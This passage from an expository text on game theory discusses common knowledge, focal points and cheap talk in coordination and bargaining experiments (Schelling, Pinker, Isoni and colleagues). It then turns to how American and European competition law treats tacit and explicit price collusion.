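Chwe applies the same idea to advertising. A person's reason to buy a new kind of computer may depend on how many others buy it, since other owners will write programs for it and exchange files. Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 with an advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Viewers learned about the computer and that millions of others had just learned about it. Chwe found that companies selling products of this kind tended to advertise on popular television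 programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. The higher price isn't conclusive evidence for his idea, because popular programmes may also reach people who are hard to reach elsewhere.

### Testing private, shared and common knowledge

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues tested this idea directly in 2014. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the game. One player is a butcher and the other a baker, and each can work alone for a guaranteed profit, or they can make hot dogs and buns for each other and earn more. The game is a stag hunt because a player who tries to cooperate while the other works alone does worse.

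The researchers varied what the players knew about the chance to earn more together. With private knowledge, a player knew about it but had no idea whether the partner did. With shared knowledge, the player also knew that the partner knew, or knew one level more than that. For common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to both players. Thomas gives these approximate rates:

| What the player knew | Chose to work together |
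|---|---|
| Private knowledge | 15% |
| Shared knowledge | 50% |
| Common knowledge | 85% |

The payoffs from working together were the same in each case, so the difference came from what players knew about each other. Under the generals' strict standard, players with shared knowledge would not have cooperated, but half of them did. Players behaved as if each further level of knowledge made the risk more acceptable.

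*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) connects this work with studies of innuendo, moral condemnation and bystanders who could help someone in need. Common knowledge doesn't always make people more helpful. When one volunteer is enough, each bystander would prefer somebody else to help, and after a public call for help, each knows that the others have heard it too.

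Advice had a less clear effect in an experiment in Rome, reported in *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012). Ninety students played a two-person version of the minimum game, with a new random partner each round. If both players chose 7, the highest number, each earned 13, and if both chose 1, each earned 7. A player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 earned only 1, so 7 was a better bet than 1 only if the partner was at least as likely to choose 7 as 1. After three rounds, players in some sessions received advice to choose 7.

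| How players received the advice | Pairs in which both chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|
| No advice | 13.8% |
| Privately, on each player's own screen | 27.3% |
| On screen, then forwarded to the partner, who confirmed reading it | 52% |
| Read aloud to everyone once | 28.8% |

Devetag and colleagues had expected reading aloud to work best, but it may have been at a disadvantage because it happened only once, while the on-screen advice appeared in every round. Even in the first round with advice, though, 80 per cent of players chose 7 when the advice was forwarded, compared with 60 per cent after the public reading. Forwarding may have worked better because the advice appeared to come from the partner. The software gave players no choice about forwarding it, but they may still have treated it as something like a promise. They learned nothing about their particular partner from the experimenter's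 announcement.

Earlier experiments by Ananish Chaudhuri and colleagues, which Devetag and colleagues review, suggest otherwise. In large groups, advice from previous players led to the best outcome only when somebody read it aloud. Giving everyone a written copy wasn't enough, even though they all knew the others had one. In a later experiment with groups of five, reshuffled every round, even reading the advice aloud failed. A message from one's partner may be enough in a pair, but someone in a larger group has to worry about several people.

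### How people recognise common knowledge

Nobody can think through an infinite list of beliefs, so people must have some shortcut. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts more than 11,000 separate beliefs in the first four levels for a group of ten people.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people treat a public event as a reason to assume every level of "he knows that she knows" at once. In one study, participants watched videos of events such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. Some participants saw the guards witness it in full view of each other, while others saw each guard witness it from behind a bookshelf. The researchers then asked whether it was justified to attribute to the guards a belief with 18 of these levels, more than the participants could have followed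 in a sentence. When the event was public, 89.5 per cent agreed that it was, compared with 17.5 per cent when each guard saw it privately.

The 17.5 per cent were wrong, and mistakes like theirs could hurt a player in a stag hunt. Someone who knows about an opportunity may assume that everybody else does too, and take a risk that their partner has no reason to take.

### Why people leave things unsaid

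If common knowledge makes coordination easier, people who don't want to coordinate in a new way have a reason to avoid creating common knowledge. Pinker develops this idea in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows . . .* (2025). He treats friendship, authority and romance as coordination games, in which two people have to act on the same understanding of their relationship. A blunt remark can make the old understanding impossible to maintain.

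Suppose a man ends a date by inviting a woman up to see his etchings. Both know what he means. If she declines, she knows that she has turned down a sexual offer, and he probably knows it too. But he can wonder whether she took the invitation literally, and she can wonder whether he thinks she did, so they can go on as friends. If he had asked her outright, neither could pretend that the offer wasn't sexual. In an earlier study that De Freitas, Huang and Pinker describe, people were more likely to think that the two speakers had such knowledge of what the other knew after a blunt proposition than after an obvious hint.

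Pinker applies the same reasoning to political power. Most people under a dictator may hate him, but each stays at home if they expect the others to. Pinker retells a Soviet joke about a man arrested for handing out blank leaflets. When the police ask why nothing is written on them, he says everybody already knows. Even a blank leaflet can threaten the regime, because people who take one in public can see each other doing so.

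Here, talk can destroy an existing equilibrium even when nobody learns a new fact from it. Citizens who stayed at home because everybody else did may now expect each other to go to the square. This is a loss only if the old arrangement was worth keeping, as it was for the friends but not for the citizens.

### Whether conventions need common knowledge

Lewis made common knowledge part of his mature definition of a convention, which Binmore thinks was a mistake. On the strict definition, something can become common knowledge only through a public event, one that can't happen without everybody knowing it has happened. The members of a large society almost never all observe each other observing anything. Yet millions of people speak French, accept gold as valuable and drive on the right. Binmore argues that if these are conventions, common knowledge can't be necessary for a convention.

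Binmore thinks that conventions usually grow by trial and error. For example, young birds of some species learn their songs from older ones and later use them to find mates, without knowing about anyone's expectations. He also cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues had groups of people bargain over money. Each group first played ten rounds against robots that steered it towards one of four possible divisions, and its members then played thirty rounds with each other. Without any public announcement, different groups settled on different equilibria, and members tended to describe their own group's result as the fair one.

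A defender of Lewis can reply that his account doesn't require people to hold infinitely many beliefs. It needs only a shared basis, such as an agreement two people have made aloud (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Each person has reason to believe that the basis holds, and it indicates to each that the other has reason to believe this too. It also indicates what both will do. They can derive as many further levels of belief as they need, but usually don't. Membership of a community can also serve as a basis. For example, two licensed drivers who have never met can assume that they both know what a red light means.

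Binmore could answer that the basis for common knowledge is never perfect, since some drivers are foreigners or drunk. That is true, but it makes the dispute partly about what "common knowledge" means. Conventions clearly work without common knowledge that is certain at every level, which almost no society has, but many probably have it in the weaker sense that it is reasonable to assume.

Public events seem to matter more for changing a convention than for keeping one. Drivers who have always kept to the left can continue by habit. But when Sweden moved from left to right in September 1967, drivers couldn't rely on habit, and each had to expect all the others to switch at the same hour. It's hard to see how sending each driver a private letter, with no mention of the letters to others, could have achieved this safely.

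### When an opponent is listening

In the cases so far, people trying to coordinate did better when more people heard the message. That no longer holds when one of the listeners wants them to fail.

In a hide-and-seek game, the seeker wants to choose the place where the hider put the prize, and the hider wants their choices to differ. In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller studied a version with four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. B would be the obvious choice for two people trying to match, because it is the only box with a different label, and this gives a hider a reason to avoid it.

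The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, so that the seeker wins a quarter of the time. But when Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri (2007) reanalysed the results in *Fatal Attraction*, they found that about 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers chose the third box, while only about 21 per cent of each chose B. As a result, the seekers won about 28 per cent of the time. A hider who chose the last box would have lost only about 15 per cent of the time.

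Crawford and Iriberri explain this with level-k reasoning. The B box stands out because of its label, and the two end boxes because of their position. A hider who expects the seeker to look in one of these picks the third box, which seems the least conspicuous. A seeker who thinks one step further looks there. Both players try to outwit an opponent who follows salience, and they choose the same box more often than chance would predict.

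If the hider tells the seeker "it's in B", the seeker should ignore it, because the hider would say whatever made her look in the wrong place. But if she overhears the hider telling a friend, she has much more reason to believe it, because the hider wasn't trying to influence her. Naming the box to an ally can ruin it as a hiding place, unless the hider suspects someone is listening and names the wrong box on purpose.

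Suppose two friends want to meet at one of five cafés while avoiding a pursuer, who also picks a café. One café is famous, but the pursuer knows this, so the friends can't safely use it. If all three choose at random, the friends meet with probability 1/5 and the pursuer is elsewhere with probability 4/5, which gives a 16 per cent chance of success. If the friends can talk privately and pick a café at random, their chance rises to 80 per cent. If the pursuer overhears and believes them, and they go there anyway, it falls to zero. In this case, the functional claim is true of overheard talk, because the friends would have done better to say nothing.

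They can sometimes solve the problem by referring to something that only the two of them remember. Both friends know which café is "the place where you lost your umbrella", but the pursuer doesn't. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this kind of shared experience personal common ground, and notes that people gossiping on a bus have to allow for eavesdroppers, as do spies. The friends' focal point now has to stand out to them without standing out to anyone else. Firms that discuss prices where a regulator can hear them have a similar reason to be indirect.

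## Talk between players who want different outcomes

In most bargaining, both sides would rather agree than not, but each prefers a different agreement. A simple example is a mixed-motive version of heads or tails, in which players A and B each choose a side of the coin. Matching on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, matching on tails reverses those amounts, and a mismatch pays nothing.

Players who want different outcomes can use talk to agree on one, but they can also argue over which to choose. Judging the effect of talk requires knowing how well they coordinate without it.

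### How conflict weakens a silent focal point

Schelling had 22 people play each role without talking. Sixteen of the As named heads, and so did 15 of the Bs. A randomly drawn pair would have matched with probability

(16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22) ≈ 0.58.

A would have earned $1.66 on average and B $1.25. The Bs who named heads were settling for the match that paid them less, but this was sensible because, against these As, heads was worth $1.45 to B and tails only $0.82.

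Stronger cues worked even when they favoured one side more heavily. In another puzzle, three people who each held one of the letters A, B and C had to write the three letters in the same order. If they succeeded, the holder of the first letter got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC. A random trio of these players would have agreed on ABC about 55 per cent of the time, whereas three people choosing blindly would write matching orders one time in 36.

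Schelling also asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies that each wanted as much territory as possible without a fight. Each commander drew a line on a map for his troops to occupy, and the armies would clash unless the lines fitted together. Most people, 14 on each side, drew the line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. When he asked people to claim shares of $100 that had to add up to no more than the total, 36 of 40 claimed exactly $50.

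In experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), even a slight difference between the players' payoffs sometimes stopped a salient label from helping them coordinate. But *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found that cues still had a strong effect when players had to divide valuable objects without talking. The cues helped pairs avoid wasting money, even when no efficient split was equal, but they also systematically gave one player more than the other.

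In a mixed-motive game, unlike a pure coordination game, the players disagree about which match is better, and one of them gets more whichever match they reach. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates these two features with the example of a couple who have to meet at one of two pizzerias. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband, so she gains more wherever they meet. But neither cares which pizzeria they go to, so they have nothing to disagree about.

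In the experiment, 200 people saw two discs on a board and each had to claim a different disc from the other player without talking. In some versions, each player's base was closer to a different disc, which made "take the near one" the obvious rule. In others, both discs were equally far from the two bases. The table shows how often players would have succeeded.

| Game | No cue | One disc nearer each player |
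|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 46% | 80% |
| Pizza Night (unequal payoffs, no disagreement) | 44% | 73% |
| Mixed-motive | 38% | 51% |

Unequal payoffs alone did little harm to coordination. People accepted them even when one player stood to get £17 and the other £4. Disagreement about the outcome did much more harm, although the cue still helped players coordinate.

The size of the gap between the prizes affected how players failed to coordinate. When the discs were worth £10 and £11 and position gave no clue, only 21 per cent of those who claimed a single disc chose the £11 one, so in many pairs both players claimed the £10 disc. When the discs were worth £4 and £17, 73 per cent chose the £17 one, and the clashes were over that disc instead. With a £1 difference, even players who had the £11 disc in front of them claimed it only 44 per cent of the time. Perhaps they expected the other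 player to claim it and were trying to avoid choosing the same disc.

### One round of talk

Suppose that neither side of the coin stands out, so the players in the $3 and $2 game have no focal point at all. If B names heads with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from heads and 2(1 − *q*) from tails. A is willing to mix the two only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 2/5. By the same reasoning, A names heads with probability 3/5. They therefore match with probability

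(3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25 = 48 per cent,

and each earns $1.20 on average. Schelling's respondents did better than this by relying on heads.

Farrell's 1987 paper on cheap talk gives a way to work out what a conversation would add. Both players announce a choice at the same moment. If they announce the same thing, they do it. If not, they go back to mixing, which is worth $1.20 to each. Let *r* be the probability that B announces heads. A then expects

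- 3*r* + 1.2(1 − *r*) from announcing heads, and
- 1.2*r* + 2(1 − *r*) from announcing tails.

These are equal when *r* = 4/13. B therefore announces heads 31 per cent of the time, and A announces it 9/13, or 69 per cent, of the time. The announcements agree with probability

2 × 9/13 × 4/13 = 72/169 ≈ 0.43.

In the other 57 per cent of cases the players still have a 48 per cent chance of matching, so their total chance is

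0.43 + 0.57 × 0.48 ≈ 0.70.

One round of talk raises the chance of a match from 48 to 70 per cent and each player's average earnings from $1.20 to $1.75. It also makes the players more stubborn, because they can still match after an announcement fails. A announces heads 69 per cent of the time but would play it only 60 per cent of the time without talk.

Each extra round of talk helps less than the one before. A second round brings the chance of a match to about 78 per cent, but no number of rounds can take it above 80. The two players earn $5 between them whenever they match, so a chance above 80 per cent would give each more than $2 on average. Neither would then offer to accept the match that pays her only $2, because she would expect more from continuing to disagree. Susan and Roberto could get as close to certainty as they liked by talking longer, because neither cared which restaurant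 they chose.

Focal points play no role in this model, since the players break the deadlock only by chance. Real players who both see that heads is the usual answer might settle on heads instead of continuing to argue.

### "If not here, where?"

Schelling thought that bargainers rely on focal points even when they can talk freely. A car dealer whose lowest price works out at $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to take off the last $7.63. People often end an argument by splitting the difference, even when the difference is large. Within a few years of the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil-producing countries had settled on equal shares in their royalty agreements.

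He explained this with an argument about where a concession can stop. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $3,000 for a car and the seller would take as little as $2,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. At $2,600, either could hold out for a better price, since the other would rather give way than lose the sale. Each should stand firm only at a price where he expects the other to expect him to. To settle, they must therefore expect the same price, and they have no reason to expect one that nothing distinguishes from the prices around it.

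A focal point gives a negotiator a reason to stop conceding there. Schelling writes that he can defend it by asking "If not here, where?" Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Similarly, an army can fall back to a river without appearing ready to fall back further.

This argument assumes that many different agreements would be better for both sides than none. That is usually true, but if the buyer's limit were $2,510 and the seller's $2,490, a focal point could affect the price by at most $20.

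It also assumes that nothing else settles the price. In practice, one side may be able to wait longer or may have another offer. Schelling knew this, but many settlements seemed to him predictable from their obviousness alone. It's hard to test that impression against examples picked after the fact.

Schelling's argument is most doubtful where it moves from silent players to talking ones. His main evidence was that silent players can find a common stopping place. Talking players presumably notice it too, but they may agree on an equal split for other reasons, such as because they think it fair or because they are equally strong. Schelling acknowledged that $50 each might seem right "for too many reasons".

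### The deadline argument

Schelling had a stricter argument for bargaining with a deadline. Suppose that A and B have until midnight to agree on heads or tails. Each keeps a current offer on record, and only the offers in place at midnight count. Changing an offer takes some time, so there is a last moment when either player can start to change one. Neither can see the other's final offer in time to respond to it, so however long they have talked, they end up playing a game without communication.

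Either player can force that silent game by refusing every earlier deal. If both know that it would end in heads, A will never agree to tails beforehand and B gains nothing by demanding it, so talking doesn't change the outcome.

Refusing tails makes sense for A only if the silent game reliably ends in heads. Suppose it ends in heads with probability *h* and in a mismatch otherwise. Waiting is then worth 3*h* dollars to A and agreeing to tails is worth $2, so A should refuse tails only if *h* is greater than two-thirds. Schelling's respondents fell short of this. An A who waited to play silently against a random B from that group could expect at most about $2.05 by naming heads, barely more than the certain $2 from agreeing to tails. If A were as unsure that he would name heads as the sample suggests, he could expect only $1.66 and should take tails. Schelling noted that a silent game may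 have no efficient outcome that players can confidently predict.

The last moves also have to be simultaneous. Schelling imagines a room with a turnstile that lets players out but not back in. A player who records an offer favourable to herself and leaves can no longer change it, so the other player has to accept it or get nothing. The first player to leave therefore has the advantage, whatever the silent game would have produced.

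The earlier talk must also leave the silent game unchanged, and it often doesn't when the players are dividing many separate things. Suppose they have to sort 100 objects of equal value into two piles and must describe the same piles at midnight. One player has demanded 80 particular objects, and the other has refused. At midnight, that demand is the only complete division anybody has described. If they tried for an equal division, they would probably choose different objects, so the player who refused may have to accept the demand simply because it exists.

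Small changes in the rules also matter. If the players could keep every object not in dispute and lose only the rest, neither would have any reason to claim fewer than all 100 at the last moment, so both would claim everything and get nothing. A deadline can therefore preserve a focal point's power, but only if the final game, played without talking, has a dependable solution that the earlier conversation hasn't replaced.

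### Ninety seconds of live bargaining

The best direct test is *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014). It used position on a board as the cue because position had nothing to do with fairness, merit or bargaining strength.

The 312 participants, students at the University of East Anglia, bargained in pairs over discs worth different amounts of money. Each disc was worth the same to both players. A player claimed a disc by clicking on it, and the other player saw the claim immediately. Players could change their claims for 90 seconds, or finish early if both ticked a box to accept the current position. The claims on the screen when bargaining ended were final, and if both players claimed the same disc, neither got anything.

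The players couldn't write to each other, but they could make quick proposals by clicking and unclicking discs. Each person played 18 games against opponents from the same small group, and could be paid for any of the games. In some games, every disc was the same distance from both players. In others, some discs were closer to one player, and the layout favoured that player if those discs were worth more.

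Only the layout distinguished the two players. Theorists such as Nash and Harsanyi had assumed that players in identical positions would expect equal treatment. Schelling objected that if both players saw a sign giving one of them $80 and the other $20, and each confidently expected the other to follow it, neither would be making a mistake. The layout was a similar but much weaker cue.

When the board held two £5 discs, nearly every pair took one each, usually within ten seconds. They managed this just as well when the discs were equally far away, so they didn't need distance as a cue. But players had clearly noticed the layout, because when each had a disc nearby, each took the nearer disc in 135 of the 155 pairs that split the money equally.

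The more revealing games had no equal split that used up all the money, so Isoni and colleagues looked for the least unequal split that did. With discs worth £4, £2, £4 and £1, for example, that split gives one player £6 and the other £5. The table shows how often each player got the larger share of such a split. The experimenters ran two of the games with separate groups in 2010 and 2012.

| Discs near the favoured player | Discs near the other player | Favoured player got the larger share | Other player got it | Both got nothing |
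|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | £5 (2010) | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| £6 | £5 (2012) | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| £4 and £2 | £4 and £1 | 68% | 25% | 4% |
| £8 | £3 (2010) | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| £8 | £3 (2012) | 43% | 32% | 24% |

If position had no influence, the favoured player would have got the larger share about as often as the other player. In the £6 and £5 game, she got it in 60 per cent of successful bargains in 2010 and in about 72 per cent in 2012. She did even better with the four discs. But in the £8 and £3 game, players paid little attention to the layout, and about a quarter of pairs ended with nothing.

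Isoni and colleagues tested ten times whether position helped the favoured player, using eight games of this kind, two of which both groups played. The effect was significant in four tests, though in one of them only at the 10 per cent level. In two others, the favoured player earned slightly less on average. Position probably did influence these bargains, though not reliably, since chance alone would produce only about one result in ten at the 10 per cent level, and two of the four were significant at the 1 per cent level.

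The discs' position had almost no influence when it conflicted with the players' financial interests. One layout put £3 worth of discs near one player and £8 worth near the other, although a split of £5 and £6 was possible. Another put £4 worth near each player and £3 worth in the middle, so following it would have given the players equal shares but wasted £3. None of the 72 pairs followed either layout. Players mostly used position to choose between splits that were equally good by other standards.

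The cues also didn't make agreement more likely. In the £6 and £5 game, 96 or 97 per cent of pairs divided all the money when position favoured somebody, and 96 or 98 per cent did when it favoured nobody. In the Pizza Night experiment, where players were silent, a cue raised success in mixed-motive games from 38 to 51 per cent. The two experiments used different stakes, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. Live bargaining apparently helped players agree much more than the cue had in silence, though the cue still had some influence over who got more.

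### Early agreements and late ones

Isoni and colleagues found that position mattered more in bargains concluded in the first 60 seconds than in later ones. They looked at every case in which the layout suggested an unequal but efficient split. Among early agreements, the favoured player earned significantly more in 8 of 14 cases, compared with only one among later agreements. If the deadline argument explained this influence, position should have mattered most for pairs who were still bargaining near the end.

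By the later stage, most players who had not yet agreed were demanding the larger share, whether or not they were the favoured player. In a game with three £5 discs, 57 pairs had not agreed after a minute. In these pairs, 50 of the unfavoured players and 49 of the favoured ones were claiming exactly £10. They then waited for the other player to back down, and if neither did, both got nothing.

Isoni and colleagues suggest that position had its effect mainly through people who were reluctant to fight for the larger share, and who might give way early if the better discs were on the other side of the board. Players also conceded early when all the discs were equally far away, though the deadline argument gives them no reason to do that. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the players who gave way had understood the deadline argument and saw no point in waiting.

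However, the comparison isn't quite a fair test of the deadline argument, because the pairs still bargaining after a minute were those who hadn't settled on the obvious split. They may have included more people who ignored position or refused to be bound by it. Still, the results show that the prospect of a silent ending didn't make these people accept the cue.

The experiment has other limits. Players could only click on discs, not give reasons. If they had been able to talk freely, they might have argued that position was irrelevant or used it as an excuse to claim more. The stakes were also small, and a player who conceded in one game could hope to do better in the next. Still, the results are evidence that a focal point can keep some of its power when people can make proposals.

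### The advantage of not being able to listen

A player who can speak may do even better if she can't hear the reply. Schelling returns to his parachutists and supposes they dislike walking. One has a radio that can send but not receive. She announces where she is and says she will wait there. Her partner may have a good case for meeting halfway, but he can't tell her, so he has to walk to her.

Schelling tested a related version in which only one of the two parachutists knew where the other had landed. Most of the uninformed parachutists stayed put, and virtually all of the informed ones walked the whole way. Knowing the other's location put the informed parachutists at a disadvantage, because only they could do anything to bring about a meeting.

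The radio has the same effect in the $3 and $2 game. If only A can speak and says "heads", B does best by choosing heads too, so the players always match and A always gets $3. Talk has made coordination more reliable by giving A all the bargaining power.

A therefore has a reason to pretend her receiver is broken. Suppose B thinks it is broken with probability *d*, and that if it works, A will give way once B insists on tails. Giving in brings B $2, while insisting brings $3(1 − *d*) on average. B should give in whenever *d* is above one-third, so A's story doesn't have to be very convincing. But if both tell the same story and then refuse to move, they will never meet.

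### Preferences that nobody can check

Bargainers can also lie about what they want, as the two friends in New York might by lying about where they are. In a simpler version, the friends are on a street 100 blocks long, one in the southern half and the other in the northern half, and agree to meet halfway between the positions they report. If they are at blocks 30 and 80 and report honestly, they meet at block 55. But the southern friend can move the meeting place 15 blocks closer by claiming to be at block 0, and the northern friend has the same incentive to claim block 100. If both lie this way, they meet at block 50 wherever they really are, and their reports reveal only which half of the street each is in.

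Heller and Kuzmics (2022), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, reach a similar result for a game in which two players each choose left or right. Each player has a number *u* between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She gets *u* if both go right, 1 − *u* if both go left, and nothing if they differ. A player whose *u* is 0.9 strongly prefers right, while one whose *u* is 0.6 prefers it slightly.

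The pair would earn the most in total by going right whenever their numbers add up to more than 1. But under this rule, a player with 0.6 would do better to report 1, since a higher report can only make right more likely. Everybody would exaggerate, so the best outcome for the pair isn't an equilibrium.

Heller and Kuzmics then ask which arrangements would survive if players could always talk again and switch to something better. They prove that in these arrangements, the players always choose the same side, choose the side both prefer whenever they agree, and communicate which side they prefer but not how strongly. When they disagree, they need a fallback that ignores the strength of their preferences, such as a norm of always going left or a lottery.

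Players can run a fair lottery without any equipment. In the $3 and $2 game, A and B could each say 0 or 1 at the same time, then play heads if the numbers matched and tails if they didn't. If B picks a number at random, nothing A says can change the odds. Both then want to follow the result, because each match is an equilibrium. They would always match and earn $2.50 each on average, compared with $1.75 from Farrell's round of announcements.

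But the players would have to agree to use the lottery. A would prefer the rule "heads whenever we disagree", and B would prefer "tails whenever we disagree". Choosing a fallback is therefore another mixed-motive game, in which a focal point could still help. The players can talk to find out whether they want the same thing, and when they don't, they can rely on whatever rule seems obvious to both.

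Such a fallback has a drawback: it treats mild and strong preferences alike. Heller and Kuzmics give an example with four equally common types of player, with numbers close to 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where one of the middle types leans left and the other right. If everybody always goes the same way, the average payoff is 0.50. If players say which side they prefer and use a fallback, it rises to 0.60. Another equilibrium does slightly better, at about 0.627. In it, players with opposite strong preferences risk a mismatch, which discourages people with mild preferences from pretending to care more. But two players facing that risk would want to talk again and avoid it, and if everybody expected this, the risk would no longer discourage exaggeration.

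### Rival attempts to set the focal point

If a focal point can decide who gets more, people have a reason to influence which option becomes focal. Schelling thought much of a negotiator's skill lies in doing this before formal bargaining begins. A committee sharing out costs may think differently if its documents call them "taxes" rather than "dues". It also matters whether the staff prepare figures on national income or on the balance of payments, and whether the members remember a particular earlier settlement.

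Claiming early gave players a small advantage of this kind in the live bargaining experiment. When position favoured nobody, Isoni and colleagues found that a player who claimed £1 more than her opponent after five seconds ended up about 19p further ahead. Among pairs who hadn't agreed within a minute, the advantage fell to about 8p. An early claim apparently worked as a proposal, mainly against people willing to settle quickly.

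A player who can't make his preferred outcome obvious may still gain by making the existing focal point less obvious. Schelling calls this adding "noise". His respondents, for example, stopped dividing the tax in proportion to income when they were given extra facts about the taxpayers. Suppose that A is 70 per cent likely to choose heads in the $3 and $2 game. B does best with heads, earning $1.40 on average. If B can confuse matters enough that A is only 40 per cent likely to choose heads, B does better with tails and earns $1.80 on average. The chance of a match falls from 70 to 60 per cent, and A's average earnings fall from $2.10 to $1.20.

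If both sides campaign, the damage can be much greater. Suppose each convinces mainly itself, so that A is 90 per cent likely to choose heads and B is 90 per cent likely to choose tails. They then match only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each had tossed a coin. Either player would gain by giving in if they knew how determined the other was, but they may find out too late. This is the clearest case in which talk between people who need to coordinate makes the functional claim true.

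Talk can strengthen a focal point too. Schelling treated the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a limit that enemies might observe in war without negotiating. He reasoned that a government wanting to use small nuclear weapons should try to blur the line, perhaps by using nuclear explosives to move earth for construction. A government that wanted the line to hold could agree to suspend nuclear tests. He thought even discussing such an agreement at length would probably help, because it would reinforce the idea that nuclear weapons were different.

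## Shared focal choices among firms and competition law

Coordination benefits everyone else on the road when two drivers keep to the same side, but it harms customers when two petrol stations settle on the same high price. Governments use competition law to make this kind of pricing harder, largely by penalising communication. Two firms can legally arrive at a high price by watching each other, but they usually break the law if they agree on it.

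### How rivals can reach a high price in silence

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, and explicit collusion when they communicate to do so. In a single round, pricing is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by undercutting the others. Repetition can change that, as in Myerson's longer game.

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge the same high price, they share a monthly profit of π. A firm that charges slightly less takes nearly all of π for one month, but the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again. If δ is the chance that the market lasts another month, a firm should keep to the high price when

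π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, that is, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need δ to be at least 1/2, four need 3/4 and eight need 7/8. The condition does not depend on the price, so firms that can sustain one price above cost can sustain many others. They still have to settle on one, and a focal point can help them do it.

In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003), Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango tested whether a legal cap on prices can help firms collude without an agreement. In the 1980s many American states capped the interest rate on credit cards, often at 18 per cent. A bank that charged exactly the cap might have wanted to charge more, so matching the cap was weak evidence of collusion. Knittel and Stango therefore estimated what each bank would have charged without the cap, given its costs and its market, and looked for banks that charged the cap when they would otherwise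 have charged less. They concluded that the caps had helped some banks collude tacitly on higher rates. They found that this was common in the early 1980s but had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national.

The banks didn't need to talk, because the cap worked much like the sign in Schelling's department store. But the evidence depends on a model of what banks would otherwise have charged, and card rates may have stayed high for other reasons. The economist Lawrence Ausubel argued in 1991 that many cardholders don't expect to borrow and so ignore the interest rate, which gives banks little reason to cut it. Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller later tested price ceilings in laboratory markets and didn't find the focal-point effect.

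### Parallel conduct in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. All three words require some kind of agreement, so a firm acting alone can't violate this section.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a new cinema in suburban Baltimore asked distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. Each had a plausible reason of its own, since cinemas in the city centre drew bigger audiences. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself prove an agreement and isn't itself an offence.

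In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the complaint mostly described parallel conduct, and plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The complaint also quoted a chief executive's public statement that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The majority didn't think this was enough, but Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought one could plausibly infer that the executive had agreed with his rivals not to compete.

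Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether tacit collusion should be legal. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a firm with few rivals can't avoid considering how they will react, and that a court could hardly order it to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a firm which raises its price and waits for others to follow in effect makes an offer that they accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. Posner himself, as a judge in a 2015 case about text-message prices, wrote that tacit collusion alone doesn't violate the Sherman Act.

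Plaintiffs therefore look for something beyond matching behaviour, such as an exchange of private information or a decision that would make sense for a firm only if its rivals did the same. Such evidence mattered in two recent cases about hotels that used the same pricing software. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court revived a suit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City in July 2026. The plaintiffs had alleged that the hotels supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, each knowing that its competitors did too. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

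### Concerted practices in European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice explained that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach an agreement. Firms may still adapt to what they see their competitors doing.

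Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, one firm can create a concerted practice by telling its rivals its future prices, even if they say nothing in return. If they accept the information and stay in the market, the law presumes that they take account of it. By the same reasoning, the listener in Schelling's letter puzzle who heard "R" and simply wrote it down would be taking part in a concerted practice.

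This makes European law somewhat broader than American law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official said in March 2026 that the Commission can pursue cases about pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement. But European authorities still need evidence of some kind of contact. If firms' prices merely move together, the authorities can infer concerted action only when there is no other plausible explanation.

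### When a public announcement counts

Firms can also communicate through the press, and competition authorities have struggled with this because customers and investors need to know firms' plans too.

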